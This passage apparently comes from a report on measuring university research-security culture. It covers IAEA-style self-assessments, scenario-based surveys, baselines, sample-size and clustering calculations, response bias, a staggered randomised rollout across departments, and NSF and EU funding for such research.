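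The nuclear industry has the most developed method for assessing a security culture. The IAEA guide combines a survey, interviews, document review and direct observation. Each can correct the others. For example, an employee may write in a survey that they always question irregularities, then tell an interviewer that they let a visitor through last week because he seemed in a hurry.

The method takes a fair amount of work. *Self-assessment of Nuclear Security Culture of Radioactive Source Users in BATAN* (2020) describes its use at five centres run by Indonesia's nuclear agency, BATAN, where a team of 17 surveyed 353 employees and 12 interviewers spoke to 60. A university could manage something similar, but it should not copy the full list of indicators. The draft guide has 300, according to *Nuclear Security Culture Self Assessment Tools* (Gariazzo, 2019). A list that long exhausts respondents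 and produces false alarms. Even if nothing has changed, a university that tests all 30 of the IAEA's characteristics at the usual 5% level should expect one or two to show a "significant" change. It should name its main question in advance and treat the rest as background.

The survey question should describe a situation, because nearly everyone will agree that security matters if asked directly. For example: "A visitor in your group is copying far more data than the project needs. What would you do this week?" The survey can then ask what colleagues would do (the descriptive norm) and what the group leader would think of somebody who reported the visitor (the injunctive norm). If most people would report the visitor but think their leader would disapprove, the university should start with the leaders.

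Interviewers can ask about the most recent real case, such as what happened before anyone signed an agreement with the newest partner. They should come from outside the security office, since few people will admit sharing a password to someone who might close the account. A reviewer can then check whether the research office heard about 30 recent agreements before or after anyone signed them. An observer might spend a morning in a laboratory on the day a new student arrives and see whose login the student uses.

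Because colleagues can recognise each other's answers even without names, the university should publish nothing about fewer than about ten people.

Universities need to measure their starting point before the programme begins. Lori Ann Schultz told the workshop that universities can count courses, forms and conversations, but can't measure how far they have reduced a risk unless they know what it was to begin with. Khairul (2024), in *Initiating NSC Self Assessments in Indonesia Operators Level Experiences*, lists finding a baseline at three research reactors among the aims of the assessment, but BATAN had been promoting security culture to its whole workforce every year since 2010. Later assessments could measure change from that baseline, but they couldn't show what the earlier campaigns had done.

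Asking people to recall how aware they were before a course is a poor substitute for measuring it at the time. People who have just taken a course tend to remember knowing less beforehand than they did, which makes the course look more effective than it was. They may also rate their own awareness lower after the course than before it, because they have found out how much they didn't know. The National Science Foundation has told universities that its research security efforts "are bearing fruit", with increased awareness of the risks. It may well be right, but checking the claim requires knowing how aware people were before.

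### How many answers it takes

Suppose that 30% of staff say at the start that they would report the visitor, and the university hopes to raise this to 45%. It wants an 80% chance of detecting such a rise (80% power) and no more than a 5% chance of announcing a change when there was none. The usual formula gives 162 respondents in each wave of the survey.

With 162 people in each wave, chance alone typically moves the difference between the two percentages by about 5.3 points, which is its standard error. The hoped-for rise of 15 points is about 2.8 standard errors. The observed difference must be at least 1.96 standard errors to be statistically significant at the 5% level, and the true rise must be 0.84 standard errors larger than that for the university to detect it four times in five.

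But the formula assumes that people answer independently, and members of a research group don't. They hear the same leader and watch the same colleagues, so the tenth answer from a group adds less information than the first. Statisticians allow for this by multiplying the required sample size by 1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*, where *m* is the number of respondents per group and *r* is the correlation between their answers. With ten respondents per group and a correlation of 0.05, the multiplier is 1.45 and the required sample rises to about 235. If only 40% of people reply, the university has to invite nearly 590 each time.

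A single department of 40 is too small to show the change reliably, even if everybody answers. The hoped-for rise from 30% to 45% would mean going from 12 people to 18, but the second number would have to be at least 21 to be statistically significant at the 5% level. The survey would miss a real improvement of the hoped-for size about seven times in ten, before allowing for clustering.

Surveying the same 40 people in both waves helps somewhat, but each person needs a code, which may make them less frank. It still might not be enough to distinguish a real change from chance. If nine people change their answer to "report" and three change theirs away from it, the total rises by six, but tossing a coin for each of the 12 would produce a split at least that uneven about 15% of the time. The head of a small department would learn more from a dozen good interviews than from a survey percentage.

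A large sample doesn't prevent bias from a change in who replies. Suppose 30% of people would report a concern, both before and after the programme, and everyone is equally likely to answer the first survey. If the programme makes those people twice as likely as others to answer the second survey, they will make up 46% of its respondents. The university will then record a rise of 16 percentage points although nobody has changed their mind. Comparing response rates between the surveys and following up a random sample of those who didn't reply would help to reveal this.

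### Introducing the programme in random order

Even an accurate before-and-after comparison can't show what caused a change. If MI5 publishes an alert between the two measurements, people will become more willing to report concerns whether or not the university has done anything.

Sampat asked at the workshop whether governments could phase in research security policies in a way that lets people evaluate their good and bad effects. A university could do this quite easily. It probably can't train and support every department at once, so it may as well choose the order at random.

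A university with 12 departments could survey all of them, then randomly assign three to start the programme immediately, three after six months, three after 12 months and three after 18 months. It would repeat the survey in all 12 every six months. Just before the last three start, the first three will have had the programme for 18 months, which gives norms that form slowly some time to develop.

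Departments still waiting for the programme show what would have happened without it. Suppose that willingness to report rises from 30% to 45% in departments with the programme, and from 30% to 38% in those without it, because everyone has read about the alert. The programme then accounts for about 7 points of the increase, not 15. To detect a difference this small, a simple comparison with the same allowance for clustering would need about 1,100 respondents on each side, and differences between whole departments could push that number higher. Several universities would probably have to run the trial together.

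The same trial can measure harm. If departments with the programme start fewer foreign partnerships than those still waiting for it, or spend many more hours on forms, the university will have direct evidence of the harm its own fairly mild measures cause. Advisers who don't know which department a dropped partnership came from could judge whether dropping it was sensible.

The university can give every department urgent protections on the first day, such as stronger logins and somebody to call, so that the last departments don't go unprotected for 18 months. Only the parts whose value is in doubt, such as case discussions or the work with group leaders, need to wait their turn. A practical difficulty is that researchers in different departments talk to each other, so some of the programme will reach people who are still waiting and make it look less effective than it is.

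Before the first survey, the university should publish its main measure and decide what result would lead it to drop the programme. Sampat suggested "sunset clauses", under which a requirement expires unless someone shows that it is still necessary. Without a rule like this, the university will probably respond to a disappointing result by making the course longer.

### Research under way

The United States has begun to fund this sort of evidence on a small scale. NSF's *Research on Research Security Program* invites rigorous empirical work on subjects including how people respond to security policies and how organisations change their culture. According to NSF's *The Research on Research Security Program (RoRS)* (2025), the agency posted the call in April 2025, was still accepting proposals in September 2026, and expects to make eight awards from $2 million, an average of $250,000 each.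 That would pay for a decent survey but not for a trial across many universities. The programme encourages conferences, planning grants and exploratory projects, so its first results are more likely to be questions and methods than firm conclusions.

An early NSF grant, *Workshop to Identify Research on Research Security (RORS) Needs in Higher Education*, gave Michigan Technological University $99,745 to bring together chief research security officers from universities whose research is growing fast, so that their experience can guide later studies. Dao said that Rice had applied to NSF to test whether methods from social science, epidemiology and economics could turn the government's anecdotes about risk into usable measures.

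According to the National Academies, Rebecca Spyke Keiser of NSF told the workshop that the agency's SECURE programme requires those it funds to evaluate their own research security work, including its effects on research. They may judge their own work too favourably, but the evaluations could at least produce records from before and after a change. In September 2025, the National Academies held a further meeting where four federal agencies and several of the workshop's speakers discussed the same measures and the data needed for them.

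The European Commission planned to open a centre of expertise in 2026 that could study whether research security measures work. It also intended to give member states a common method for testing how well their research organisations withstand an incident, including through simulations. Taking part is voluntary, so the countries that volunteer may not be typical. Simulations have an advantage over most of the methods above, because the people running them know exactly what happened and can record who noticed, who reported it and how long that took.
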